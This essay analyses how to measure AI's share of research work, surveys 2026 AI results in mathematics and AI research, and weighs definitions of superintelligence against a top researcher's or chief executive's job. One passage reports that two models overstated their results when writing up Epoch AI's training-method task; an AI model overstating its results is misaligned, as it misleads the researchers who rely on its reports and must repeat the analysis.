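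Suppose a researcher spends 20 hours a week writing code, 12 running and analysing experiments, and 8 deciding what to try next. An agent then takes over the coding, so the researcher spends only 2 hours checking it and puts the other 18 into analysis and planning. Measuring by the new week instead of the old one lowers the share of the job that AI leads from 50% to 5%, even though the agent is just as capable, because coding now takes only 2 of the researcher's 40 hours.

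Anthropic's index has this problem in principle because it weights tasks by human working time, as The Rundown AI notes. If Anthropic updates the weights, the index could level off or fall while Claude takes over more work. Fixing the weights at a named date would avoid this, as a fixed date would for the charter's "most economically valuable work".

A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls the share of work done by AI a relatively useless measure, because having AI changes what work a company does. A laboratory with cheap AI agents may run hundreds of small experiments it would never have paid a person to run. Counting those experiments as automated research would exaggerate how much human work AI had replaced, but ignoring them would leave out much of what AI contributed.

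A job title is stable enough for a milestone only if it comes with a date, because the job can change. OpenAI's safety framework already does this by comparing AI's help with what researchers could do in 2024. OpenAI could do the same for its 2028 target by publishing a description of what its researchers did in October 2025, when Altman announced the goal. Otherwise "a legitimate AI researcher" could come to mean someone who supervises a hundred agents, and the AI would have to do the supervisor's job as well as the 2025 researcher's.

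Even a dated description covers only research as people do it. Epoch points out that an AI system may not need to write a memo of its findings if it can pass them to other AI systems in another way. The system might also improve AI by methods that don't resemble human research. It could then fail at several tasks on the list and still make the people who used to do them unnecessary.

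## What the AI systems of 2026 can do as researchers

It is easier to judge an AI system's finished result than to judge whether the system can do a researcher's job, because experts can check the result no matter how much the researcher's duties have changed. AI systems produced hundreds of new results in 2026, most of them in mathematics and theoretical computer science. People chose the problem in all five cases below, but how much of the other work they did varied widely.

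| Result | Who chose the problem | Who did the work | How people checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disproof of the unit distance conjecture (May) | Paul Erdős posed it, and OpenAI gave it to a model | An internal OpenAI model | Mathematicians read the proof |
| Counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture (July) | Akhil Mathew prompted the question | Claude Fable, with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic | A short calculation, repeated in proof checkers |
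| Proof of the Riemann hypothesis (November) | Alpöge | Alpöge and Claude | The proof checker Lean |
| Proof that VP ≠ VNP (November) | Anthropic and OpenAI, separately | AI models at both companies | Lean |
| Linear-time algorithm for minimum spanning trees (November) | Three computer scientists | GPT-6.2 Astra had the main ideas, and the three simplified them | The three verified it themselves |

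A proof checker is a program that tests every step of a proof written in a formal language.

### Points one unit apart

Erdős asked in 1946 how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives almost 2*n*. He knew that cleverer grids do slightly better, but he conjectured that no arrangement does much better. His conjecture was that, for any fixed number ε above zero, every large enough set of points has fewer than *n* to the power 1 + ε such pairs.

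The model proved him wrong. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog by the computer scientists Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch, reports that for some fixed positive ε, there are arbitrarily large sets of *n* points with at least *n* to the power 1 + ε pairs. If ε were 0.01, a set of 10¹⁰⁰ points could have 10 pairs for every point, and a set of 10²⁰⁰ points could have 100. The improvement is far too small to see in a drawing, but it keeps growing as the sets get larger.

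The paper has no human authors. Lijie Chen used the model to find the proof, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney verified it. OpenAI (2026) notes that a 2005 book called the problem possibly the best known in its field, so others had already tried to solve it.

Experts were impressed, with some reservations. The model used existing mathematical tools that apparently nobody had applied to this problem before, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work in mathematics, said in the article that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new that nobody saw coming". Several mathematicians added that proving Erdős right would probably have required new insights, while finding a counterexample did not. The disproof is therefore weak evidence against Zahavy's view that language models can't make Einstein's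 kind of jump, but much better evidence that they can work independently. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that was "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026).

### A counterexample that takes minutes to check

On 20 July Alpöge announced in a joking post on X that the Jacobian conjecture was false, as Monash Lens reports in *'hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx'*. The conjecture is about formulas that move points, such as the one that sends each point (*x*, *y*) to (*x*, *y* + *x*²). This formula bends the plane without changing any areas, and subtracting *x*² from the second coordinate puts every point back.

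The Jacobian determinant measures how much a formula stretches or shrinks space near each point. Mathematicians conjectured that if a polynomial formula has the same nonzero determinant everywhere, another polynomial formula can undo it. Alpöge's counterexample is a formula in three dimensions. Checking it requires computing the determinant and finding two points that the formula sends to the same place, since no other formula could then send both back.

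In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao noted that checking the counterexample takes very little time, but that brute force would have been highly unlikely to find the formula. The search for record-breaking primes is therefore a poor comparison. In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) repeated the check in Isabelle, another proof checker. They report that Alpöge credited Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the formula.

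### Two formulas that look almost the same

The proof that VP ≠ VNP concerns two ways of turning a square table of numbers into one number. If the top row is *a*, *b* and the bottom row is *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. For larger tables, both formulas use every possible way of choosing one number from each row and column, and multiply the numbers in each choice. The permanent adds all the products, while the determinant adds half of them and subtracts the others. A table with 20 rows and 20 columns has about 2.4 quintillion products.

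The determinant has a shortcut. Adding a multiple of one row to another doesn't change the determinant, so a computer can turn much of the table into zeros and finish the 20-row case in a few thousand steps. This doesn't work for the permanent, because the shortcut depends on the determinant's minus signs. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut, at least for methods that only add and multiply. VP is the class of formulas that have such a shortcut, and the permanent is one of the hardest formulas in the larger class VNP.

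Anthropic's proof, which Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), shows that the number of steps needed for the permanent of a table with *n* rows is at least

$$2^{\,c(\log n)^{4/3}} = n^{\,c(\log n)^{1/3}}$$

where *c* is a positive constant and the logarithm is to base 2. A shortcut would need at most some fixed power of *n*, such as *n*³ or even *n*¹⁰⁰. The power on the right-hand side grows with *n*, so for large enough tables it passes any fixed one. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day, with a slightly weaker bound, as Aaronson (2026) recounts in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The best known method still takes about 2ⁿ steps, so the exact difficulty of the permanent remains open.

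People supplied the question, the definitions and much of the older theory. Anthropic's proof adapts ideas from the mathematician Volker Strassen and ends with diagonalisation, which Aaronson calls "the oldest trick in the book". But AI wrote both proofs, and neither used Geometric Complexity Theory, which researchers had spent years developing to separate the permanent from the determinant. Choosing a different approach from the experts is part of a researcher's job, even when someone else has chosen the problem.

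### How much people contributed

People contributed more to the claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis but understand that proof less well. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from its expected value. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that the final work took from 6 October to 16 November. Alpöge, a number theorist, started from a simpler problem in which two ideas fitted together and guided Claude to a setting where the same combination might work. He credits Claude with the decisive idea that followed and says he has not mastered large parts of the argument.

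He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code with no comments. He chose not to publish a version in ordinary prose, which ran to more than 250,000 pages. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the formal statement correctly expressed the hypothesis, that the code compiled and proved exactly that statement, and that several independent checkers accepted the proof. These checks leave no reasonable doubt that the proof is correct, but they don't show why the hypothesis is true. According to Maier, nobody can yet explain the proof from beginning to end.

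It is hard to tell how much Alpöge's expertise mattered. *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026), a post by the number theorist who writes the blog Persiflage, describes him as perhaps the individual most adept at getting new theorems out of AI, but says it is unclear how much of this is skill and how much is access to better models and more computing power. A fair test would give the same model to several number theorists and to someone who knows no number theory, and compare how far each got.

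The division of labour is clearer for the spanning tree algorithm. A minimum spanning tree is, for example, the network that connects every town in a region with the least cable. A linear-time algorithm finds it in time proportional to the size of the problem, so twice as many possible links take only about twice as long. Earlier algorithms either came extremely close to linear time or relied on random choices. *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree* (Khanna, Putterman and Song, 2026) presents an algorithm that runs in linear time without random choices. Aaronson quotes the three researchers' statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", with minimal intellectual help from them. They verified the argument, then simplified and clarified it so that other computer scientists can learn from it, which nobody can yet do with 17 million lines of Lean.

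Sometimes people contribute little more than the question. On 6 October OpenAI released hundreds of results from the internal model behind the Navier–Stokes proof. Most came from a single prompt to a single agent, according to *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026). OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average amount of computation at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) gives the total number of results as 377. It also cites a Quanta article that contrasts them with Alpöge's months of expert guidance. Expert guidance is evidently unnecessary for many open problems, even if the Riemann hypothesis needed it.

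### An experiment in biology

AI systems have produced fewer such results in experimental science, because running experiments is slower and gives noisier results than checking proofs by computer. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that they had connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory and asked it to find a cheaper way of making a protein without living cells. GPT-5 proposed mixtures of ingredients, the laboratory tested them, and GPT-5 used the measurements to design the next round. After six rounds and more than 36,000 mixtures, it had cut the cost to 40% below the previous best.

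This is the same cycle that the robot scientist Adam completed in 2009. But Adam's makers built it for yeast genetics, whereas GPT-5 is a general model that also writes essays and code, so the objection that the machine is too narrow is weaker. The task was still convenient, because people chose the goal and prepared the ingredients, and the protein glows green, so an instrument can measure how much of it each mixture produces. GPT-5 found a better recipe for one protein, which is useful research but does not require a new theory of how cells work.

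### Three studies of open-ended research

In all these cases, somebody had already decided what would count as success. Much research starts with a vaguer question, and the researcher has to work out what to measure, which results to trust and whether the answer is interesting. Three studies tested AI systems on AI research closer to this kind of work.

Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two research questions whose original investigators had not yet published their work, so the agents couldn't find the answers online. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the original investigators rejected both results. Two attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, since agents that succeeded half the time would still fail both attempts in a quarter of such studies. The investigators may also have preferred their own approach.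 The study does show that an agent can do all the engineering in a project and still produce a result that an expert would not accept.

Epoch AI set a narrower task in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026). It asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed, without having seen the human method. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. For example, if the human method had raised a score by 20 points, GPT-5.6 Sol's method would have raised it by 3 points and Claude Fable 5's by 0.4.

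Both models also overstated their results when they wrote them up. A small improvement can be worth having because other researchers can build on it, but if the report is unreliable, somebody has to repeat the analysis before deciding what to do next.

Epoch AI also tested two newer models that had already been exposed to the human method. They did better but still did not fully solve the task. Their scores don't measure how well they would have done without that exposure, for the same reason that a leak would spoil the 1911 test. But the results show that a model can be exposed to an idea and still fail to make it work.

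TasteVal gave a much more favourable result. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) designed it to measure research taste, the ability to choose informative experiments and draw the right conclusions from them. Participants designed experiments and interpreted the results on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so that fast programmers could not beat better scientists who code slowly. Compared with the best attempt on each task among 24 recruited experts, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with the computing power used for experiments. It would need about 43 hours of computing where the best expert needed 100.

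That is a demanding human standard, and the result undermines the common view that AI can write the code but people have to choose the experiments. But Jaffe and Sherburn chose the tasks, and the experiments had to be ones the coding agent could run, so this doesn't show that Opus 5.5 could choose a research programme.

### Why checkable problems favour AI

A reliable check lets an AI system make use of rare successes. Suppose a model finds a correct proof in one attempt out of a hundred. In 500 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or more than 99%, and a proof checker can then find it. Without a way to tell which attempts are correct, picking one at random still gives only a 1% chance of being right. An AI company can also use the checker during training by rewarding the model whenever a proof passes.

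But a measurable result isn't enough by itself, because Epoch AI's task had one too. Testing a training method requires an expensive experiment, and a small improvement may be due to chance. Lean can check a proof at little cost and gives the same answer every time. The models on Epoch AI's task had far fewer chances to fail and try again than a model looking for a proof.

Starting from a given problem also removes a lot of work. By the time a model attempted the Riemann hypothesis, mathematicians had spent more than 150 years defining everything in it and establishing that it was worth proving. TasteVal's fixed set-up also meant that nobody had to decide which software to use or whether the data were suitable.

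A check can also reward the wrong thing. In *GPT 6.2 Astra is superhuman in mathematical optimization*, Rybin (2026) gave Astra dozens of open optimisation problems of the kind used to plan deliveries or design networks. A single agent, running for about half an hour on each problem, outperformed specialised software that people had developed over many years. Rybin then asked Astra to minimise a specified measure of error in an image-recognition network. The resulting network correctly labelled every training image but only 70% of new images, compared with 85% for a normally trained network.

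Astra had followed the prompt. Rybin had deliberately described the task as an optimisation problem and never mentioned new images, so the result doesn't show that Astra is bad at training networks. But a researcher who wanted a useful network would have had to notice that the stated target was wrong, and finding the right target is often most of the work in open-ended research.

Differences in what gets published exaggerate the gap. A company announces the problems its model has solved, while a study such as Epoch AI's reports every attempt. A model could produce hundreds of new theorems whether it succeeds nearly every time or fails on most problems. OpenAI's October release included statistics on how many problems it had attempted, which makes its results better evidence than a list of successes alone.

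### Whether the gap is only a matter of months

Perhaps AI is just reaching open-ended research a little later than other research, rather than being especially weak at it. The models in the two unfavourable studies were already out of date when Anthropic released its proof that VP ≠ VNP. Claude Opus 5.5, which did well on TasteVal, is newer than Claude Fable 5, which did badly on Epoch AI's test. Because these two tests used different models and different tasks, they can't show how much of the gap in results came from the kind of research.

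The trend on TasteVal supports this explanation. Jaffe and Sherburn found that AI's efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. Extrapolating back from 2.3 at that rate implies that the best model in December 2025 was less than a quarter as efficient as the best human expert. A study done then would have correctly concluded that AI had poor research taste, and readers might have taken this for a lasting limitation.

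Forecasters have recently underestimated AI in mathematics as well. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that forecasts on the site Metaculus put the proof in the 2040s as recently as July, and around 2035 just before Alpöge announced it. Not everyone updates their forecasts often, so forecasters' real expectation by then was probably somewhat earlier. As another sign of the pace, OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* reports that an internal model whose training began on 28 August had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems by 21 September.

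These examples come from mathematics, though, where a model can check its answers. Mowshowitz quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer known for warning that AI could cause human extinction, who argues that the same methods should make AI good at "anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. Much of AI research is testable, since an engineer can measure whether a new model is faster or makes fewer mistakes. Whether a model's aims are safe, or which experiment would change researchers' minds, is harder to test because researchers disagree about what a good answer would look like.

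Progress on one set of problems does not guarantee progress on a harder set. Fortnow thinks VP ≠ VNP provides no technique for settling its more famous relative, P versus NP, which he describes as "far out of reach for man or machine". But prediction markets put the chance of a resolution before 2028 above 50%. Mowshowitz considers that an overreaction, even though he is usually quick to expect rapid progress.

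The months explanation is probably right about much of the gap in ability. AI's judgement in choosing experiments has improved too quickly for the failures of mid-2026 to count as evidence of a permanent limit. But the explanation is a prediction about later models, and AI hasn't yet met a criterion just because it will probably do so next year. A direct test would be to repeat Epoch AI's study with the latest models and a method that human researchers had not yet published. It would also help to repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with dozens of questions, mixing human and AI papers so that the reviewers didn't know which were which.

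### Which versions of the research criterion AI meets

| What AI has to do | Status in December 2026 | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Solve important open problems that people choose and can check | Met in mathematics and theoretical computer science | The five results above and OpenAI's October release |
| Propose experiments and learn from them, with a measurable goal | Met in narrow settings | GPT-5's work on protein production |
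| Choose experiments as well as experts do | Partly met | TasteVal's eight tasks, all in AI research |
| Invent methods as good as those of leading researchers | Partly met | The spanning tree algorithm, but only 15% and 2% of the human gain in Epoch AI's test |
| Turn an open-ended question into work that experts accept | Unmet in the available tests | Two rejections in the study by Kirgis and colleagues |
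| Adapt as generally as a human scientist (Bennett) | Partly met | Results across most areas of mathematics, with far fewer in experimental science |
| Take over all the human work needed to speed up science and technology (Karnofsky) | Unmet | People still choose the problems, run most laboratories and judge open-ended results |

Hassabis's 1911 test isn't in the table because nobody has tried it with a model that is both capable enough and free of later knowledge. The Riemann proof makes success more plausible than it seemed at the start of the year, but Alpöge gave Claude a precise statement to prove, and the 1911 test would require a model to find the statement itself, as Einstein did.

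How much the results in mathematics count for also depends on what people think research is for. If its purpose is to establish what is true, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis is complete research. Persiflage tells students that the goal is understanding, and by that standard the work has barely started. Turning 17 million lines of code into an argument that people can follow is also a research task, and Claude may end up doing much of it, but Lean can't check whether an explanation makes sense to a reader.

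For Bennett's and Karnofsky's versions, the most informative evidence would be a problem that an AI system chose for itself and that other researchers then decided to work on. Collecting this evidence would take a long time, because even human scientists often need years to find out whether a question was worth asking.

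## Whether a top researcher's job requires superintelligence

Altman has at times described superintelligence roughly as an AI system that can do what the best human researchers do, which is choose good problems and solve them. One objection is that the best human researchers aren't superintelligent, so a machine that does their job need not be either. Whether this objection holds depends on what superintelligence means, and on whether the machine only has to do the job or has to do it far better than anyone else.

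### Whom a superintelligence has to beat

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early definition in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His machine can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". It therefore needs a large lead over the cleverest individual, and it needs that lead in everything. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* has the best-known definition, an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in virtually every field of interest. Bostrom also describes several forms it could take:

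- Speed superintelligence can do whatever a human mind can do, but much faster.
- Collective superintelligence is a large number of smaller minds that together far outperform any existing system, including any existing organisation, in many very general fields.
- Quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and vastly smarter, roughly as people are smarter than chimpanzees.

In June 2026, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind set a much higher standard for superintelligence. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses AGI to mean a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, whereas a superintelligence has to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They suggest comparing it with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. The AI has to do reliably better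 in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

Without the date limit on technology, the experts could build a superintelligence and give it the problem, so no machine would be guaranteed to beat them.

*Isn't ChatGPT already a general intelligence?* (2025), a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, separates two levels that other writers often merge. "Superhuman AI" is better overall than the smartest individuals, possibly by only a little. "Superintelligence" is so far ahead that individuals and real-world groups cannot compete with it. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) defines superintelligence relative to AGI rather than to people, as "dramatically more capable than even AGI". Any gap in OpenAI's definition of AGI is therefore also a gap in its definition of superintelligence.

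| Definition | Compared with | Lead required | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | The cleverest person | Far ahead | All intellectual activities |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | Greatly ahead | Virtually all fields of interest |
| OpenAI, 2023 | AGI | Dramatically ahead | Unstated |
| If Anyone Builds It, 2025 | Individuals and real-world groups | They cannot compete | Every practically important field |
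| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of experts over ten years | Reliably better, in a tenth of the time or less | Virtually all tasks |

None of these definitions mentions a job.

### How Altman describes it

Altman's descriptions are more concrete. In late 2024 he imagined scientific progress running at three or even ten times its present rate, year after year, and said this "would feel like superintelligence had arrived", according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman predicts superintelligence will trigger a 10x surge* (2024). This describes an effect that could have other causes. For example, millions of merely competent AI assistants might triple the pace of research. A superintelligence might also fail to do so if, as Altman guessed in August 2025, big advances need new instruments and experiments, however hard an AI thinks about existing data.

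He gave that answer to the interviewer Cleo Abram, who had also asked him what superintelligence means and how people will know when they have reached it. In The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), he described a single system that does better AI research than OpenAI's whole research team, runs OpenAI better than he could, and is better than other people at their jobs. This is the closest he comes to a definition. It compares the AI with a group as well as with individuals and covers many jobs, but it doesn't specify how much better the system has to be.

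A month later Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that AI would plausibly soon make scientific discoveries "that humans cannot make on their own". *Sam Altman thinks AI will surpass human intelligence by 2030* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as saying that this would "start to feel like" superintelligence, so such discoveries would be an early sign of it. But it is hard to tell whether a discovery qualifies. AI proved that VP ≠ VNP after people had failed to for more than 45 years, but nobody can show that people would have kept failing. If "on their own" means without machines, the record-breaking primes found by computer would also qualify.

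In New Delhi in February 2026, Altman said that superintelligence "at some point on its development curve" would make a better chief executive of a major company than any executive, "certainly me" (quoted in full in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman says not even the CEO's job is safe from AI*). *Sam Altman says early superintelligence could arrive by 2028* (Deepali, 2026) reports that he also expected future systems to outperform leading research scientists. His remark about chief executives describes what superintelligence would eventually be able to do, not what defines it. On his wording, an early superintelligence might still be worse at the job than a good chief executive.

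So it would be unfair to criticize the New Delhi remark as a bad definition. But readers who remember only that superintelligence means AI that can replace the best scientists are treating the remark as a definition, and that definition is worth testing.

### The objection

Suppose an AI counts as superintelligent once it is able to do the job of a top researcher. The argument against this is short:

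1. Some people do the job of a top researcher.
2. No person is superintelligent.
3. Therefore, doing the job of a top researcher does not require superintelligence.

The conclusion follows because a job can't require something that everybody who does it lacks. The first premise, that people already do this job, is a fact about current laboratories. The second, that none of them is superintelligent, is true on any definition that demands a large lead over the cleverest people, since nobody has a large lead over a group that includes themselves. Good's machine has to surpass even John von Neumann, who, in a story retold in *Intermediate Superintelligence*, was given a puzzle with a neat trick and instantly solved it the long way, by summing an infinite series in his head.

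Someone could reject the second premise by comparing the machine with average people. By that standard, a top researcher would also be superintelligent, at least in her own field, because she is far better at research than the average person. The world would then already contain thousands of superintelligences, and the word would mean no more than "brilliant".

The objection therefore defeats "able to do the job" as a definition. The definition is off target, because excellent human-level work meets it.

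Even if the job doesn't require superintelligence, any AI that can do all of it will probably be superintelligent. AI abilities are uneven, and Genewein and colleagues expect even the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. By the time a system masters the part of research it finds hardest, which currently seems to be deciding what is worth doing, it may be far ahead of people at everything else. If so, doing the job would be good evidence of superintelligence. The strength of that evidence depends on how uneven AI abilities still are by then, which nobody knows yet.

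### Doing the job better than anyone

Altman's own wording mostly avoids the objection, because he says "better" and not "able". No person does research better than every person.

This version sets too low a threshold, though. If a newcomer produced 5% more good results than the previous best researcher in her field, colleagues would be impressed, but they would not call her superintelligent. The same lead is no better reason to call a machine superintelligent.

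A big lead in one field isn't enough either. Claude Opus 5.5 beat the best human experts by a wide margin on TasteVal, but TasteVal covers only one part of AI research, so the result isn't evidence of how well the model would do in law, medicine or raising money for a laboratory.

A test that counts finished projects could also give a far cleverer machine only a modest lead over human researchers. *Intermediate Superintelligence* points out that someone on an assembly line can't work faster than the line, and that AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for expensive training runs. It leaves open whether a superintelligent AI would be only three times as productive at AI development, because progress comes from a long series of small results that nobody can skip, or a thousand times as productive, because people keep missing breakthroughs that the existing data would support.

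### Being the best at every job

The objection also fails against a machine that does every job as well as the best person in it. The objection assumes that people already do the job, but nobody can do every job at that level, since a top researcher is not also a top surgeon, barrister and novelist.

Whether such a machine is superintelligent depends on the definition. It doesn't satisfy Good's or Bostrom's, because it only matches the best person in each field, and it doesn't satisfy the standard of outperforming tens of thousands of experts. But it would have an advantage that no individual has, because it could notice that a method from one field solves a problem in another without the two specialists having to meet. Genewein and colleagues accept that a system that reached only expert level across a broad set of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence, between AGI and what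 they mean by ASI.

*Intermediate Superintelligence* uses its title for slightly stronger AI, which modestly exceeds people at almost all economically meaningful tasks. Altman's answer to Abram also describes AI at about this level, but only because it includes the clause about other people and their jobs. Without that clause, it would describe an outstanding manager who is also an outstanding scientist.

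### A country of geniuses

Another reply is that even if one artificial researcher were no more than excellent, there would always be more than one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described "powerful AI" in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, running as millions of copies, and working at 10 to 100 times human speed. He summed this up as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

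A million copies working at ten times human speed would do ten million years of research in a year. At that rate, they would match the 300,000 years of work by DeepMind's hypothetical experts in 11 days.

But years of work aren't results. *Intermediate Superintelligence* asks what a million Einsteins would achieve on one project and expects diminishing returns, because many of them would end up doing routine work or waiting for data. The effect of waiting is easy to calculate:

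$$S = \frac{1}{w + (1-w)/k}$$

- *S* is how many times faster the whole project goes.
- *w* is the share of the original time that went on waiting for experiments, which thinking can't shorten.
- *k* is how many times faster the thinking gets.

With thinking 100 times faster, a project that was half waiting finishes about twice as fast. One that was a tenth waiting finishes about 9 times as fast, and one that was a hundredth waiting about 50 times. The same country of geniuses could be overwhelming in mathematics and only somewhat ahead in the study of human ageing. (Cleverer researchers might also need fewer experiments, which the formula ignores.)

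Amodei makes the same kind of allowance. He expects powerful AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10, a tenfold speed-up that would meet the standard in Altman's 2024 remark for that one science. People in an online debate disagreed about whether this means he believes in superintelligence. Some thought a country of geniuses obviously qualified, while others thought the achievements he predicts were too modest. As one participant suggested, much of the disagreement may be about how hard it is to change the physical and social world, rather than how clever the machines are.

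I think a country of geniuses can qualify as superintelligent as a whole, even though no copy in it does. Bostrom's collective form of superintelligence allows for this, and Genewein and colleagues let a single ASI consist of millions of instances. The drawback is that superintelligence then depends on hardware. A model that is an excellent researcher when one copy runs on one computer may be superintelligent when it runs on a million. A claim that a model is superintelligent therefore has to include the number of copies and their speed.

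### Better equipment or a new kind of mind

Some critics think "superintelligent" is the wrong word even for the whole country. They argue that speed, memory, copying and shared knowledge let a mind do more of what minds already do, just as a crane lifts more than a builder but is still lifting. On this view, such AI is well equipped, but "superintelligent" suggests thoughts that people could never have, and none of these advantages provides them.

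The advantages of digital systems are not in dispute. Genewein and colleagues list faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move between computers, perfect copying and direct sharing of experience. All of these grow with computing power. *Intermediate Superintelligence* adds that a team of AIs never has to wait for its one expert, because it can clone the expert, and estimates that such advantages could make AIs several times as productive as equally intelligent people.

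The critics are right that this is not Bostrom's quality superintelligence, but it could still be superintelligence under his general definition, which is about performance and has no condition on how the system achieves it. A country of geniuses that won every contract from a firm would be outperforming that firm even if each genius thought in a familiar way.

More equipment can probably also produce a different kind of mind. *If Anyone Builds It* mentions that human brains seem broadly similar to chimpanzee brains but are three to four times larger. If size is most of the difference, then a larger brain of much the same kind produced algebra, which a chimpanzee would not discover even with unlimited time.

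One version of the objection holds that a machine's result is a real product of intelligence only if a motivated person with enough time could in principle learn to understand it, so no such result would be permanently beyond people. That may be true, but "enough time" could mean decades. Reading Alpöge's 250,000-page prose version of the Riemann proof at 20 pages a day would take 34 years. A mathematician may be able to understand any given page but not have time to read the whole proof.

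### Beating people who use AI

Should a superintelligence have to outperform researchers who use AI? Human researchers have equipment too, which now includes AI, so comparing a superintelligence with unaided people might seem unfair.

Taken literally, the requirement can't be met. If the researchers have the same AI, they can submit its answer as their own and at least tie. The definition would be contradictory in the same way as one that counts only the work people still do better than machines. Naming a date fixes both definitions. Genewein and colleagues chose the technology of 2010, before modern language models.

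They also consider a different repair, under which an AI would be superintelligent if it did virtually as well alone as it did together with a large group of people. They call this "human obsolescence". Suppose a researcher alone solves 5 problems a year, an AI alone solves 12, and the two together solve 15. The AI solves far more than the researcher, but she still adds 3 problems, so it isn't yet superintelligent by this standard. It would be if the two together solved only 12.

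Chess went through a similar change. In 2005, two amateurs with three ordinary computers won a tournament open to any mixture of people and machines. Today a person adds little or nothing to the best chess program. Nobody thinks a chess program is superintelligent, so the standard must also require breadth. Genewein and colleagues note that even if the standard covered all fields, somebody would have to tell the machine what people find useful, which is partly why they kept their original definition. The obsolescence test is still attractive for research because a company could run it on real projects, with and without people, and wouldn't need 30,000 experts.

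### Building a superintelligence

The last reply is that an AI able to do a top AI researcher's job could lead to something clearly superintelligent through recursive self-improvement.

This describes a cause of superintelligence rather than defining it. If anything that leads to superintelligence were itself superintelligent, the people who invented neural networks would be superintelligent too. Good was right to define the ultraintelligent machine first, by what it surpasses. He then observed that such a machine could design better machines, because designing machines is an intellectual activity.

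An excellent artificial researcher may also fail to set off runaway growth. Suppose each round of improvement adds half as much as the one before. If the first adds 10 points on some scale of ability, the next adds 5, then 2.5, and the total never exceeds 20. If each round instead adds 10% more than the last, the gains are 10, 11, 12.1 and so on, and the total grows without limit. An excellent artificial researcher could produce either pattern. Genewein and colleagues think runaway growth is possible but expect frictions to slow it at some point that nobody can yet identify. *Intermediate Superintelligence* predicts a messy period lasting years, if not decades.

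None of this is a reason to ignore the milestone. A smoke alarm is useful even though smoke isn't fire.

### The chief executive's job

Altman uses his own job as a marker almost as often as he uses a researcher's. In *My excellent Conversation with Sam Altman* (Cowen, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen suggests that an AI might run parts of OpenAI, such as the finance department, and Altman replies that he means an AI running the whole company. He wants OpenAI to be the first big company with an AI chief executive.

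The same basic objection applies to running a company. People run companies and no person is superintelligent, so the job doesn't require superintelligence. The claim "better than any executive" avoids this objection but is much harder to check than the same claim about research. A company has one chief executive at a time and can't repeat the year with another, and its profits may rise for reasons unrelated to the executive, such as a rival's bankruptcy.

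Equipment matters even more here. A chief executive would need 2,500 hours, more than a year of full-time work, to talk with each of 5,000 employees for half an hour. An AI could hold all the conversations in one afternoon. It might then run the company better than anyone ever has, even if its judgement were no better than an ordinary executive's.

A superintelligent machine with superb judgement could still lose a chief executive's job to a person, because part of that job is to be believed by investors, ministers and nervous staff. Altman says that people trust other people far more than an AI, "even if they shouldn't", according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman*. By contrast, the proof checker Lean accepts a correct proof no matter who wrote it.

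A chief executive is responsible for lawyers, engineers and accountants, but she only has to judge their work well enough. An AI's success in the job would therefore be weak evidence that it had expertise in all those fields. Executives can also use AI, as researchers can, so a rival with access to the same system should be able to tie with it by taking its advice. An AI chief executive might hasten superintelligence by putting more money into AI research, but again, that wouldn't show that the job requires superintelligence.

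### Moderate and overwhelming superintelligence

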